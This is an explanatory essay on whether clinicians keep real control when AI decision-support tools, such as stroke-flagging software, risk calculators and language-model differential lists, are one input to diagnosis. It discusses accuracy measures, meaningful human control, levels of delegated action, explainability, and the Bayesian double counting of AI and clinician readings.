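# Human control and autonomy when AI decision support is one input to clinical diagnosis

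## What a decision-support tool contributes to a diagnosis

Clinical decision support is software that gives a clinician patient-specific information or recommendations for a decision about care. Hospitals and general practices use it to read scans, estimate a patient's risk of disease and, more recently, propose diagnoses from a written description of a case. Manufacturers sell many of these products as support, which implies that the software supplies one input for the clinician to weigh with others, such as the patient's history and test results, and that people make the decision. A few systems are at the limit of this report's scope because they issue a result or start a treatment without a clinician approving each case.

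If the description is accurate, clinicians and patients keep control of diagnosis and treatment. Its accuracy depends first on where in the clinician's work the tools are used, what form their output takes, when the clinician sees it and how often it is right.

### The steps of a diagnosis

Suppose a man of seventy has become short of breath over the past month and goes to his doctor. She takes a history and learns that he now sleeps propped on three pillows and that his ankles swell by evening. When she examines him, she hears crackles at the base of both lungs. She now thinks heart failure is the most likely cause, but chronic lung disease and anaemia are also possible. She orders a blood test, an ultrasound of the heart and an electrocardiogram (a recording of the heart's electrical activity), and each result makes one explanation more likely and another less likely. She prescribes a drug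 that drains excess fluid and sees him again a week later. If he is breathing more easily, that is further evidence of heart failure.

The National Academies' *Improving Diagnosis in Health Care* (2015), written by a US expert committee, describes diagnosis as a cycle. Clinicians gather information, interpret it and form a working diagnosis, which may be a single disease or a list of candidates (a differential diagnosis). They repeat these steps until they judge that they know enough. Some first hypotheses come from fast pattern recognition, as when a doctor sees the bull's-eye rash of Lyme disease. In ambiguous cases, the doctor works more slowly, considering what findings each candidate disease would produce and whether the patient has them. Once the list is down to one or two, the clinician checks that the leading diagnosis accounts for all the signs. This check matters most before a risky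 test or treatment. According to the report, the aim is to reduce uncertainty enough to choose the next step well, so treatment can begin before the diagnosis is certain. Clinicians seldom reason with explicit numbers. According to *Transforming clinical reasoning*, a 2026 article, they typically form, test and refine hypotheses using rules of thumb and ready-made schemas.

Software can contribute at any of these steps. A chatbot can collect the history before the appointment, and a digital stethoscope can classify a heart murmur during the examination. A language model can add hypotheses. Image software can mark a suspicious area on a scan, an alert system can recalculate a patient's risk as new results arrive, and a prescribing program can recommend a drug and a dose. At each step, the doctor may also have information that the software lacks. If the breathless man stopped taking his heart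 tablets in the spring, a program will have that information only once somebody enters it.

### Three examples

Software that flags suspected strokes on brain scans is used under severe time pressure. When a clot blocks one of the brain's large arteries (large vessel occlusion), brain tissue dies by the minute, and a specialist can often remove the clot if the patient arrives soon enough. In 2018 the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) permitted the marketing of Viz.AI Contact, the first product of this type. While the first-line team reads the computed tomography (CT) images as usual, the algorithm analyses the same images and texts a specialist if it detects a suspected blockage. The specialist must still open the images on a clinical workstation. The alert saves time because, under usual care, the patient waits for a radiologist to read the scan and then call the specialist. Radiologists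 still read every scan, including those the software does not flag. The FDA's *Intended Use of Imaging Software for Intracranial Large Vessel Occlusion* (2022), a letter to health care providers, notes that an unflagged scan may still contain a blockage.

A calculator of long-term cardiovascular risk is an older and far simpler decision-support tool. The clinician enters the patient's age, sex, blood pressure, cholesterol, smoking status and a few other facts, and an equation estimates the chance of a heart attack or stroke, commonly over the next ten years. A result of 12% means that about 12 in every 100 people with the same entries would have one in that period, if the equation suits the population. The calculator does not diagnose a present illness. Its result helps the doctor decide whether to offer a statin or a blood-pressure drug, and doctor and patient usually have weeks to discuss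 it.

A clinician using a language model, a program that learns from very large quantities of text, enters the history, findings and results and receives a list of possible diagnoses, usually with reasons. *Artificial intelligence and clinical reasoning*, a 2026 interview study with trainee general practitioners in Germany, reports that the trainees often used such models to look for diagnoses they had not thought of. One trainee said, "I let myself be inspired, but I don't let myself be persuaded." This describes an intention, and interviews cannot establish how often the trainees acted on it.

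### What the clinician sees, and when

The form of a tool's output determines how much reasoning is left to the clinician. A measurement or a highlighted region leaves most of it, since a clinician who is shown an unusual patch of lung must still work out why it looks that way. *Introducing AI to the molecular tumor board* sets out the distinction imaging specialists make between computer-aided detection, which marks the location of a possible lesion, and computer-aided diagnosis, which may also grade the lesion as benign or malignant or propose candidate diagnoses. A risk score combines many facts into one number but leaves open what level of risk justifies action. A ranked list of diagnoses shows the alternatives, whereas a single diagnosis leaves the clinician to supply them. A treatment recommendation leaves the least reasoning to the clinician, because it also includes a judgement about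 which harms are worth risking for which benefits, and patients differ on that.

*Effects of Type and Timing of Clinician-Facing AI Support on Patient Trust* (Schaffernak, Cecil and colleagues, 2026) reduces this range to a contrast between descriptive and diagnostic support. In its fictional eye consultations, descriptive software highlights features in an image of the retina, and the physician works out the diagnosis. Diagnostic software also suggests a preliminary diagnosis, which the physician reviews. The stroke flag doesn't fit neatly into either category. Officially, it changes the order in which people look at scans, and the FDA says that such devices provide no diagnostic information. Yet a specialist who receives a phone alert about a suspected blockage has, in practice, received a diagnostic hypothesis.

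The timing of a tool's contribution can vary independently of its form. Schaffernak and colleagues call the use of a tool concurrent when the physician looks at its output alongside the primary evidence, and sequential when the physician assesses the evidence before consulting the tool. The order matters because a physician who has already committed to a view can compare the output with it. Researchers also worry that concurrent use encourages automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on automated suggestions.

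Some tools require doctors to enter their own diagnoses before seeing any suggestions. *Diagnostic omission errors in acute paediatric practice*, a 2006 study, examined a reminder system for children's doctors. The system's first screen asked for the patient's details and the doctor's own diagnoses and plans, and a second screen then showed up to ten suggestions. Doctors could then revise their plans, but they could not change their original entries. A general-purpose chatbot does not enforce this order, so it depends on the doctor's habits. The German trainees typically described forming their own view first. The stroke flag can reverse the order, because its message can reach the specialist before they have seen any images.

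### How often a tool is right

Four proportions describe the accuracy of any test with a yes-or-no result, whether it is a blood test or an algorithm. Sensitivity is the share of people with the disease who test positive. Specificity is the share of people without the disease who test negative. Positive predictive value is the share of positive results that are correct, and negative predictive value is the share of negative results that are correct.

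*Automated detection of hyperdense artery sign on non-contrast CT*, a 2026 validation study, tested stroke-detection software on scans from 159 patients. The software looks for the bright appearance that a clotted artery can have on a plain CT scan.

| | Blockage present | No blockage | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software flags the scan | 80 | 7 | 87 |
| Software does not flag it | 25 | 47 | 72 |
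| Total | 105 | 54 | 159 |

The columns give a sensitivity of 80 out of 105, or 76%, and a specificity of 47 out of 54, or 87%. The rows give a positive predictive value of 80 out of 87, or 92%, and a negative predictive value of 47 out of 72, or 65%. A doctor making a diagnosis needs the predictive values, because she knows whether the software flagged the scan and wants to know whether the patient has a blockage. Sensitivity and specificity start from whether the patient has a blockage, which is what she is trying to find out.

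The predictive values in the rows also transfer less well to other groups of patients. Two-thirds of these 159 patients had a blockage, because the researchers drew the group from a setting where blockages are common. If 30% of patients had one, the same detector, with the same sensitivity and specificity, would have a lower positive predictive value (71.5%) and a higher negative predictive value (89.5%). A hospital that reads "92% of alerts are correct" in a brochure therefore learns little without knowing which patients were tested.

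Sensitivity and specificity also vary. *Diagnostic Test Accuracy of Artificial Intelligence in Large Vessel Occlusion*, a 2026 meta-analysis of 11 studies with 10,937 patients, reports a pooled sensitivity of 87% and a specificity of 95% for stroke-flagging software, with large differences between the studies. Part of the variation comes from the location of the blockage. In one multi-centre evaluation cited in *Artificial intelligence in neurovascular surgery*, the software detected more than 87% of blockages in the main trunk of the middle cerebral artery but only 69% of those in the next branches along. Patients with these more distant blockages may also benefit from having the clot removed.

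The other two examples need different measures. A risk calculator returns a percentage, so someone has to choose the threshold for high risk. A lower threshold identifies more of the people who will fall ill, but also labels more people who will not as high risk. For a language model's list, evaluators commonly check whether the correct diagnosis is among the first few entries. A longer list passes that test more easily but is less helpful to a busy doctor.

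### The end of the "Greek Oracle"

Programs that propose diagnoses are much older than language models. In 1959 Robert Ledley and Lee Lusted described diagnosis as a problem in probability, which meant that a computer could in theory do it, according to *Artificial Intelligence in Digital Self-Diagnosis Tools*. By 1971 a group at Leeds University had a system for acute abdominal pain. MYCIN, a 1970s program with about 500 rules, used a physician's answers to questions about a patient with an infection to list the likely bacteria in order of probability. It could explain its reasoning, and its developers took great care over the interface, but they wrote in *Human Engineering of Medical Expert Systems* that it "was never used routinely in patient-care settings".

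INTERNIST-1 was more ambitious still, because it was meant to cover all of internal medicine. Jack Myers, a celebrated diagnostician at the University of Pittsburgh, began work on it in the early 1970s with the computer scientist Harry Pople, and the medical student Randolph Miller joined them a little later. Miller (2010), in *A History of the INTERNIST-1 and Quick Medical Reference (QMR) Computer-Assisted Diagnosis*, reports that contributors spent two to four weeks on the literature of a single disease. They scored each finding from 0 to 5 for how strongly it pointed to the disease, a rough counterpart of predictive value, and from 1 to 5 for how often patients with the disease had it, a rough counterpart of sensitivity. To consult the program, a doctor translated the case into a fixed vocabulary, which grew to about 5,000 findings, then entered the findings and watched the program work.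 One case usually took 60 to 90 minutes.

By 1990 two of the project's developers, Miller and Masarie, had turned against this way of working. In *The Demise of the "Greek Oracle" Model for Medical Diagnostic Systems* (1990), they argued that early developers had built on an over-ambitious model of diagnostic support, and that this helped to explain why so few doctors had adopted the programs. In the model they rejected, as Shortliffe summarises it in *Knowledge-Based Systems in Medicine* (1991), the physician brings a problem to the machine, answers its questions and otherwise defers to its style of dialogue and its recommendations. Miller and Masarie objected that this wasted the physician's skill as an observer and gave the user too little control over how to apply the program's knowledge to the case at hand. Miller later wrote that few clinicians "lost all their diagnostic abilities when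 faced with a difficult case".

Their replacement, Quick Medical Reference (QMR), kept the store of medical knowledge but let the doctor lead the consultation. A doctor could ask which findings would best confirm a suspicion of lupus. She could also enter her own diagnosis and get back the findings it explained, the expected findings that the patient lacked, and the checks worth making next. Answers came within seconds or a few minutes, but they could be long. Four findings, including fever and a heart murmur, produced 135 ranked possibilities. Miller argues that the clinician should lead because diagnosis involves drawing out a patient's story over time and sometimes trying a treatment to see what happens, and that software should be an adjunct to the clinician's skill.

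Some of the case against the oracle no longer applies. A language model accepts ordinary prose and answers in seconds, so a doctor no longer loses an hour using it. The argument from observation has held up better, because a model that works from a written case depends on what somebody noticed, asked about and wrote down. However, the history of QMR is weak evidence that doctors do stay in charge. It records how the designers thought doctors should use software, and the product's sales eventually faltered, which Miller attributes to poor training.

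### What the tools can do in 2026

Far more studies test algorithms on old records than in patient care. *Artificial Intelligence for Clinical Decision Support in Internal Medicine* (Taj, Osman and colleagues, 2026) searched five databases up to the end of May 2026 for studies that gave clinicians a program's output during live care and compared the results with usual care. Nine qualified, six of them randomised trials. The care patients received improved fairly consistently. Tarabichi and colleagues ran a trial with 598 emergency patients who had sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. A warning flag combined with an automatic message to a pharmacist cut the time to antibiotics from 3.0 hours to 2.3. Yao and colleagues tested software that reads electrocardiograms for signs of a weakly pumping heart. Among 22,641 primary care patients, new diagnoses of the condition rose from 1.6%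 to 2.1%.

Evidence that patients live longer is weaker. Four of the nine studies reported fewer deaths, but three of those four were not randomised, so other changes in the hospitals may account for some of the difference.

The only trial of a language model in the review involved 50 physicians and found no improvement in their diagnostic reasoning. It dates from 2025 at the latest, and models have advanced so much since then that it is a poor guide to how well a current one can interpret a written case. The result also does not show whether the model had little to add or the physicians made little use of what it added.

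Taj and colleagues conclude that an alert's benefit seems to depend as much on who receives it and what they do next as on the model's accuracy. In the largest study they include, Escobar and colleagues followed 43,949 hospital stays in which a program had warned that a patient might deteriorate. At hospitals that had the system, the hourly scores went first to nurses at a remote site, who reviewed them. Deaths within 30 days were about 16% lower, in relative terms, at these hospitals than at those still waiting for the system.

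## What it means for a clinician to keep control of a diagnosis

A hospital policy that the doctor always decides gives her formal authority, the recognised right to make the decision and to depart from the software's output. Effective control is the ability to judge that output on its merits and act on that judgement in the case at hand. Suppose a man with breathlessness and swollen ankles attends a clinic whose software proposes chronic lung disease and an inhaler. His doctor has formal authority even if she knows nothing about the software. She has effective control if she can recognise that the proposal does not account for his having stopped his heart tablets in the spring, and has the time and means to order an ultrasound of his heart.

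People can have formal authority without effective control, or the reverse. A locum on his first night shift may have full authority to dismiss an alert but no way of assessing it. A nurse with twenty years on a cardiac ward may see at once why the alert is wrong but have no right to cancel the order that follows from it. With tools sold as support, the locum's position is the bigger worry, because a hospital can grant formal authority in one sentence of a policy, while effective control requires knowledge and time.

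### Autonomy and accountability

Doctors sometimes describe the same worry as a threat to their autonomy. Funer and Wiesing (2024), in *Physician's autonomy in the face of AI support*, define a physician's professional autonomy as the freedom to judge what is medically indicated and to propose it to the patient. They distinguish it from the profession's right to set its own standards and from the freedom of conscience that lets a doctor decline to perform an abortion. Professional autonomy is meant to promote the patient's health and well-being while respecting the patient's own choices. General rules cannot cover every patient, so doctors need discretion to depart from them. Doctors have no right, however, to recommend something that makes no medical sense, even though patients may refuse treatment for a bad reason or for none.

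Funer and Wiesing accept that a tool may legitimately narrow a doctor's autonomy if it serves patients better. They argue that a doctor has no right to ignore a tool once there is proof that patients do better when doctors use it. She keeps the right, and sometimes has the duty, to reject a recommendation when she has arguments that it is not the best one for this patient. Autonomy in this sense is different from control. A doctor who understands an output but rejects it because she dislikes computers has effective control over the diagnosis, but professional autonomy does not cover her rejection.

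Accountability means having to answer for the result, and the law can place it on someone who had little control. A statement that the clinician remains responsible is therefore no evidence that she is in control. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven (2018), in *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems*, point out that some forms of legal liability require only a causal link between a person and a harm, while criminal responsibility usually also requires knowledge, intention, capacity and opportunity. They warn that holding people responsible when those conditions are missing may be unfair and hard to enforce in court.

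### The argument and its premises

The case that clinicians keep control has three premises:

1. The tool supplies only one of several inputs to the decision.
2. The clinician weighs that input independently.
3. The clinician is free to depart from it.

The conclusion is that the clinician keeps control of the diagnosis. The premises and this conclusion are plausible for a doctor with a risk calculator and a half-hour appointment. In other settings, each premise can fail, often in ways a product description would not reveal.

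Counting the inputs to a diagnosis is misleading when the AI tool influences the other inputs. If the software ranks lung disease first, the doctor may order a breathing test and a chest X-ray and leave out a heart ultrasound. She then has four or five pieces of evidence, most of which she sought because of the ranking. A colleague's second opinion adds little if he read the software's output first, and a history collected by a chatbot may contain only answers to the chatbot's questions.

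To weigh an AI tool's output independently, a doctor has to judge how much to trust it using something other than the output itself. She can't do that if she has no idea how often the tool is wrong about patients like hers, or if she has only forty seconds to consider the output. She may also see on a scan what the tool's alert led her to expect. Or she may count one fact twice, for example by treating high blood pressure as a further reason for concern when it has already raised the tool's risk score.

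Funer and Wiesing know of nobody who wants to require doctors to follow software recommendations, but they worry that the recommendations will become "quasi-commands" because a doctor who rejects one may fear the legal consequences. Staff shortages can have a similar effect by leaving no time for a proper review. They add that, in fields outside medicine, people who disagree with a program often need far more and better evidence than its recommendation was based on.

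The premises also support a conclusion of effective control only if weighing an input independently includes being able to recognise when it is wrong. If it only means considering other things as well, nearly every clinician does it, but the premises then establish little more than formal authority. Whether a clinician can recognise a wrong output depends on her, the tool and the shift she is working, so a manufacturer can't show that she has this ability by calling the product "support".

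### Meaningful human control

The most developed philosophical account of this kind of control comes from the debate over autonomous weapons. Campaigners and governments had called for "meaningful human control" over lethal force without a detailed theory of it. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven tried to develop one that would also apply outside the military.

Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven deny that a person's presence in the loop is enough for control. Someone who is "merely pushing a button in a reflex when a light goes on", a phrase they take from Horowitz and Scharre, contributes to the outcome without the information or options to steer it. Others have both but cannot respond properly under the circumstances, or misjudge what the system can do. *Reasons underdetermination in meaningful human control* (2025) adds that systems are hard to supervise when they work at a speed and scale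 far beyond human capabilities. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven base their alternative on the work of the philosophers Fischer and Ravizza, who hold that people are responsible for an action when the process that led to it responds to reasons and is their own.

They derive a *tracking* condition from responsiveness to reasons. The whole system, including its operators and their screens, must respond to the relevant facts and to the human moral reasons that matter in the circumstances. If those facts or reasons had been different, the system would have behaved differently. In one of their examples, an image classifier separates wolves from huskies without error, but only because most of the wolf photographs have snow in the background. It would label a husky in the snow a wolf. Blackman and Veerapen (2025), in *On the practical, ethical, and legal necessity of clinical Artificial Intelligence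 explainability*, quote a well-known medical counterpart from earlier work. A model treated asthma as protection against severe pneumonia, but asthmatic patients had done well because hospitals treated them aggressively in intensive care. A doctor who used the model to decide which patients could safely go home might have discharged some of those in most danger.

The *tracing* condition requires at least one person involved in designing or using the system to understand what it can do, what effects it may have, and that others can rightly hold them responsible for those effects. The engineers of the stroke software may know that it detected only 69% of blockages in the smaller branches of a brain artery, but assume that radiologists will allow for this. If a radiologist then accepts full responsibility for her reports but believes that the software misses almost nothing, nobody meets the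 condition.

Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven add a duty to check in advance. Before take-off, a pilot should check, or have someone else check, whether the aircraft's automatic systems will let him do what he ought to do in an emergency. Designers have a duty to make this check feasible. Hospital doctors seldom choose their own software, so whoever buys and tests it has to do most of this checking.

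One limitation of the account for diagnosis is that the reasons a system tracks need not be the clinician's. A system can be under meaningful human control because it follows the reasons of designers or policy-makers, even when those reasons are bad. A hospital that tunes its alerts to shorten patients' stays might satisfy both conditions even though the doctor at the bedside does not know why the alerts come when they do. Van Cauwenberge, Van Biesen and colleagues (2022), in *Many roads lead to Rome and the Artificial Intelligence only shows me one road*, used the two conditions in an interview study of physicians' attitudes to decision support. They take tracking to mean in practice that a system can adjust its behaviour to factual or moral input. Diagnostic software usually accepts a new blood result, but it seldom has anywhere to record that a patient would rather risk a missed cancer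 than have another biopsy.

In *Meaningful Human Control over AI for Health?*, Hille, Hummel and Braun (2023) reviewed how writers on health use the concept of meaningful human control and found no robust version of it. They propose widening the concept to cover enabling and evaluating control as well as exercising it. The three-premise argument is only about exercising control, so it leaves out whether anyone trained the doctor to use the tool and whether anyone checks her decisions afterwards.

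### Reasoning with a tool, and disagreeing with it

A clinician's room for judgement depends partly on how she and the software divide the work. *What Are Humans Doing in the Loop?* (Salloch and Eriksen, 2024) uses an existing classification of three kinds of system. A conventional system takes in patient data and gives the doctor a statement to consider. An integrative system requests, gathers and presents the data itself, and writes them into the record. A fully automated system replaces some of the doctor's reasoning and changes who has the authority to decide. The stroke flag, the risk calculator and the language model are all conventional as long as people decide what data they receive. It is harder to claim that an integrative system is only one input, because it also shapes the rest of the evidence.

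Salloch and Eriksen complain that laws and guidelines call for a human in the loop without making clear what that person should do. Their answer draws on the philosopher Onora O'Neill's reading of Kant, in which people who reason together are "fellow workers" and none of them can dictate the conclusion. On this view, a clinician interprets an AI tool's outputs rather than merely receiving them. If the hospital has a process for it, she also shares her judgements with the people who build and adjust the tool. She might tell them how accurate it must be for a given task, or how much accuracy she would trade for speed in an emergency.

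The patient contributes knowledge to the diagnosis as well as preferences that deserve respect. If the doctor tells the breathless man that the software ranked lung disease first, he may reply that his breathing was fine until he stopped taking his tablets. His reply is evidence about whether the ranking is right, and a consent form would probably not have prompted it. *Beyond Algorithmic Oversight* (2026) gives the clinician the related role of a moral interpreter, who helps patients reach decisions that fit their values and needs authority over the software's outputs to do so.

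Salloch and Eriksen offer co-reasoning as an ideal and say that it is not a blueprint. It suits a decision about statins, which can wait for weeks, far better than a decision about a stroke, when the patient may be unable to speak. Still, it gives the human in the loop a definite job, and a clinician who can say only that she accepts an output is not doing it.

A clinician's reasoning matters most when she and the tool reach different diagnoses. Some conflicts arise because she has misread the file or the software has misclassified a blurred image, and these can be resolved by finding and correcting the error. Conflicts are harder to resolve when neither has made an obvious error and the evidence gives some support to both diagnoses. Some philosophers set conditions for "meaningful disagreement" with software. The clinician must be able to see how the evidence could lead to the software's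 diagnosis, because she cannot argue with a bare label. She must accept that she may be wrong. If she rejects a suggestion that seems reasonable, she must give a reason, as she would when dismissing a colleague's second opinion. She also makes the final decision, since software cannot take responsibility for it.

Without such conditions, doctors may start to avoid conflict. A doctor who expects to have to justify every departure from the software's recommendation may stop proposing rare diagnoses, and another may simply wait for the software's answer and adopt it. Funer and Wiesing describe another way of avoiding conflict. If a guideline recommends one treatment and the software another, and the doctor cannot resolve the conflict because the software gives no reasons, she may see no option but to present both recommendations to the patient and let him choose, although he is usually the person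 least equipped to decide.

### Where advice becomes delegated action

*From Decision Support to Delegated Clinical Action* (Liu and Liu, 2026) sorts clinical software into five levels, mainly by whether the software can carry out an action and whether a person must authorise each action.

| Level | Liu and Liu's name for it | An example that would fit |
|---|---|---|
| A0 | Informational support | A ten-year risk of heart attack or stroke, shown as a percentage |
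| A1 | Advisory decision support | A language model's list of possible diagnoses |
| A2 | Human-confirmed execution | An antibiotic order that is ready to send once a doctor approves it |
| A3 | Bounded delegated action | Renewal of a repeat prescription under a fixed protocol, with no doctor approving each one |
| A4 | Adaptive autonomous management | A program that runs a patient's treatment for months and revises its own plan |

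The risk calculator would move from A0 to A1 if it also recommended a statin. Liu and Liu classify each task and action separately, within the workflow where the software operates, so the stroke flag has no single place on the scale. Its suggestion that an artery is blocked is advice, and a specialist makes the diagnosis. But the software sends the message without anyone approving it, which fits the description of A3. This delegated action is small, since a false alarm takes a specialist a few minutes, but it determines which scan she opens next.

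On Liu and Liu's scale, software begins to prepare actions that are ready to carry out at level A2, but a clinician must give explicit, informed authorisation for the particular case before anything happens. At A3, the software begins to act without that authorisation, and advice becomes delegation. Because authorisation must be informed, a doctor who approves forty prepared orders in two minutes has in practice delegated the decisions, even if the system is at A2 on paper. Under a draft law that Utah published in November 2026, a review similarly counts as meaningful only if a licensed clinician has assessed "the specific output for the specific individual" before the patient receives it (Nonalgorithmic, *Utah tested autonomous AI. Now it writes down the rules of engagement*, 2026).

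*A six-level clinical autonomy framework for artificial intelligence in dentistry* (2026) defines its levels in much the same way. At its advisory level, software analyses and recommends but carries out nothing by itself, and a clinician must approve each output. Scales like these rank software by what it is permitted to do, so they are a much better guide to formal authority than to effective control. Liu and Liu record how strongly an output influences the decision, but they don't use that influence to determine the level. An A1 tool that doctors never question may shape more diagnoses than an A2 tool that they check carefully.

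### Hard cases

Suppose software flags a weakly pumping heart from an electrocardiogram in which the doctor can see nothing abnormal. She may override the flag but cannot tell when she should, so she lacks effective control over that output. She can still control the diagnosis by ordering an ultrasound, which will show how well the heart pumps, unless she must decide before she can get one. A ten-year risk estimate is a harder case, because no test today can show whether it is right for this patient.

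Another doctor has accepted 200 suggestions in a row, each time after checking the findings and for good reasons. Her record looks the same as that of a colleague who clicks "accept" without reading, so counting overrides cannot distinguish them. Under the counterfactual test from the tracking condition, only she has effective control, because only she would have noticed if a suggestion had been wrong. She may lose that control over time, since she may check less closely after so many correct suggestions, and skills she no longer uses may fade, which ethicists call de-skilling. Her agreement is also less independent if she takes her reasons from an explanation supplied with the suggestion.

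A doctor's good judgement is of limited use if she sees only the cases that software passes on to her. In *The case for delegated AI autonomy for Human AI teaming in healthcare*, Jia, Evans, Porter and colleagues (2025) propose letting an algorithm act alone on cases that meet defined criteria and support clinicians on the others. They argue that this would improve overall performance and might reduce the time clinicians spend on review. The doctor could have effective control over every case she reviews but none over a patient whose scan the algorithm had cleared, because no clinician would read that scan. Current stroke-flagging software avoids this problem as long as radiologists also read the unflagged scans.

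Under the proposal, the people who write the criteria and audit the results would have most of the control over the cleared cases. In *Governing Embodied AI in Clinical Care* (2026), an article on clinical robots, Liu and Liu make the general point that control has to lie where intervention can affect outcomes. Holding the reading doctor responsible for scans she never saw would make her accountable for decisions outside her control.

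### Whether control requires an explanation

Many powerful tools cannot explain their outputs in a way a doctor can follow, and critics argue that these "black boxes" deprive doctors of control. In *Explainability for artificial intelligence in healthcare*, Amann, Blasimme and colleagues (2020) hold that developers who could provide explanations but don't are "intentionally undermining a physician's capacity to control for possible misclassifications". They fear that doctors using a black box will practise defensive medicine and follow its output to avoid questions. They argue that an explanation would let a doctor resolve a disagreement with the software, whether the doctor or the software was wrong.

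Blackman and Veerapen reviewed 34 publications from 25 journals on whether explanations are necessary and found neither a consensus nor a trend over time. They conclude that the arguments so far do not show that explanations are necessary. In their view, some critics wrongly assume that using a black box means automating the decision, or that using a tool means relying on it alone. A clinician can consult a tool without agreeing with it. She still has the history, the examination and the other tests, and both law and ethics require her to be critical.

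They support this with a dilemma about treatment recommendations. If the doctor has other knowledge to build a plan on, she can weigh an unexplained output against it. If she has none, an explanation would not help, because she could not assess it and would have to rely on the tool's tested performance anyway.

Blackman and Veerapen point out that doctors already often work without explanations. They cite estimates that up to two-thirds of patients get no biomedical explanation for at least one of their symptoms. About half of the recommendations in clinical guidelines rest on expert opinion alone, and doctors use guidelines without giving up their own judgement. They reject the popular comparison with magnetic resonance imaging because the radiologists who interpret those images do understand the physics.

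This is a good reply to the sweeping claim that black boxes destroy control. In the electrocardiogram case, an ultrasound settles the question even if no one can say what the software detected. But the reply assumes two disputed premises of the argument for control, that the tool is one input among several and that the clinician weighs it critically. She may be unable to weigh it critically even though she has a legal duty to do so.

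The dilemma also leaves out doctors with partial knowledge, which includes most doctors some of the time. A doctor may be unable to estimate a pneumonia patient's risk of death, yet know enough to be alarmed if an explanation shows that asthma lowered the tool's estimate. Blackman and Veerapen would reply that open reporting of the training data and testing should expose such faults. London, whom they quote in opposition to Amann and colleagues, adds that even a simple model would have learned the danger of asthma from fuller treatment records. Both replies depend on developers and hospitals doing that work before the tool reaches the doctor.

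Blackman and Veerapen argue that because explainable algorithms are a subset of all algorithms, the best explainable one can at most equal the best of all. That is true of the algorithms alone, but a patient gets the joint decision of an algorithm and a doctor. Suppose that a black box is wrong in 5 cases out of 100 and the doctor catches none of the errors, while an explainable tool is wrong in 8 but the doctor catches half of its errors and rejects none of its correct answers. The explainable tool then leads to 4 wrong decisions and the black box to 5. Experiments are needed to test whether explanations help doctors catch errors, and Blackman and Veerapen cite evidence that clinicians struggle to tell accurate predictions from inaccurate ones.

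Funer and Wiesing's position lies between the two camps and fits the definition of effective control better than either. A doctor does not need to understand how the tool produced every recommendation, since doctors practising evidence-based medicine judge a treatment by whether it works. But someone must have evaluated the tool reliably, and she needs enough information to judge whether its recommendation suits her patient. How much she needs depends on the consequences of the decision. For the flagged electrocardiogram, it may be enough to know how often the software is wrong about similar patients and how far such a flag should change her own estimate.

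## How much one input should change a diagnosis

Bayes' rule, a theorem of probability, determines how much an AI tool's output should change a clinician's estimate of how likely a diagnosis is, given what she already knows about the patient. A clinician who weighs the output on its merits changes her estimate by that amount. The rule is a standard for judging how she uses the tool, even if she never does the calculation herself.

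### From error rates to a probability

Suppose a CT scan shows a small lump in a man's lung. About 10% of patients like him have cancer, and the rest have something harmless, such as a scar from an old infection. Software with a sensitivity of 90% and a specificity of 85% analyses the scan and flags the lump as suspicious.

Among 1,000 patients like this man, 100 have cancer, and the software flags 90 of them. It also flags 15% of the 900 without cancer, which is 135 people. Only 90 of the 225 flagged patients have cancer, so the flag raises the man's probability of cancer from 10% to 40%. If the software had not flagged his scan, he would be one of 775 unflagged patients, of whom 10 have cancer, and his probability would have fallen to about 1.3%.

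Odds make the calculation shorter. The odds of a disease are the probability that a patient has it divided by the probability that he does not, so a probability of 10% means odds of 1 to 9. The probability that a patient is ill and flagged is P(ill) × sensitivity. The probability that he is well and flagged is P(well) × (1 − specificity). Dividing one by the other gives the odds of disease among flagged patients:

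odds after the flag = [P(ill) / P(well)] × [sensitivity / (1 − specificity)]

The left-hand bracket is the odds before the flag. The right-hand bracket is the positive likelihood ratio, the factor by which a positive result multiplies the odds. Here the ratio is 0.90/0.15, or 6, which turns odds of 1 to 9 into 6 to 9, a probability of 40%. For an unflagged scan, the ratio is (1 − sensitivity)/specificity, or about 0.12.

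The same ratio takes a patient who started at 1% to only 6%, and one who started at 50% to 86%. *The likelihood ratio and its graphical representation* (Habibzadeh and Habibzadeh, 2019) distinguishes the ratio for a positive result from the ratio for one specific value. If a program calculates a score and flags everything above a cut-off, a score just above the cut-off is usually weaker evidence than one near the maximum, but a doctor who sees only the flag cannot tell them apart.

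### When the doctor and the software repeat each other

The man's doctor now reads the scan herself and also thinks the lump looks malignant. Suppose her readings have a sensitivity and a specificity of 80%, which gives a likelihood ratio of 4. *Likelihood ratios*, a guide for clinicians, describes the usual rule for a series of tests, which is to multiply the starting odds by each ratio in turn. Multiplying by 6 and then by 4 gives odds of 24 to 9, or 73%.

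That rule is correct only if the two readings are independent both among patients with cancer and among patients without it. But her reading and the software's come from the same image. If a scar with a ragged edge looks like cancer to her, the software will probably flag it too. The table shows how many patients out of 1,000 both would call suspicious.

| | Independent readings | Readings that largely repeat each other |
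|---|---|---|
| Patients with cancer | 72 | 77 |
| Patients without cancer | 27 | 99 |
| Probability of cancer when both are positive | 73% | 44% |

Neither her accuracy nor the software's differs between the columns, but she and the software are wrong together about 99 healthy patients instead of 27. This lowers the joint likelihood ratio from 24 to 7. Her judgment that the lump is suspicious raises the probability from 10% to 31%, and the software's flag should then multiply the odds by only 1.75.

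Suppose a needle cannot reach the lump, so the doctor must either operate now or repeat the scan in three months. If surgery is justified above a probability of 60%, a doctor who multiplies the ratios will operate on this man, and a doctor who allows for the overlap will wait. The first doctor counts some of the evidence twice, although consulting two sources and finding that they agree looks like careful practice.

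Double counting is much older than AI. *A Novel Bayesian General Medical Diagnostic Assistant Achieves Superior Accuracy* gives the example of a knee that is painful, swollen and red. In arthritis these are all signs of one inflammation, so a program that scores them as three separate clues will overstate the evidence. Holleman and Simel (1997), in *Quantitative assessments from the clinical examination*, measured the effect in patients having their lungs checked before surgery. They scored each method by the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUC), on which 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Multiplying the likelihood ratios of seven examination findings scored 0.69, which was worse than using the single best finding alone (0.75). Three findings that the researchers selected statistically scored 0.79.

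Professional analysts make the same assumption. *Evidence synthesis to inform model-based cost-effectiveness evaluations of diagnostic tests* examined 22 British assessments of medical tests, 16 of which modelled tests in combination. In most of those 16, the analysts either did not discuss dependence between the tests or assumed there was none.

However, independent evidence can greatly change the probability of disease. *A Bayesian Framework for Human–AI Collaboration* (Amin, Bennouna and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a disease that affects one person in 1,000. The doctor and the software each detect 70% of cases and wrongly flag 1% of healthy people. A flag from one of them raises the probability of disease to only 6.5%, but independent flags from both raise it to 83.1%.

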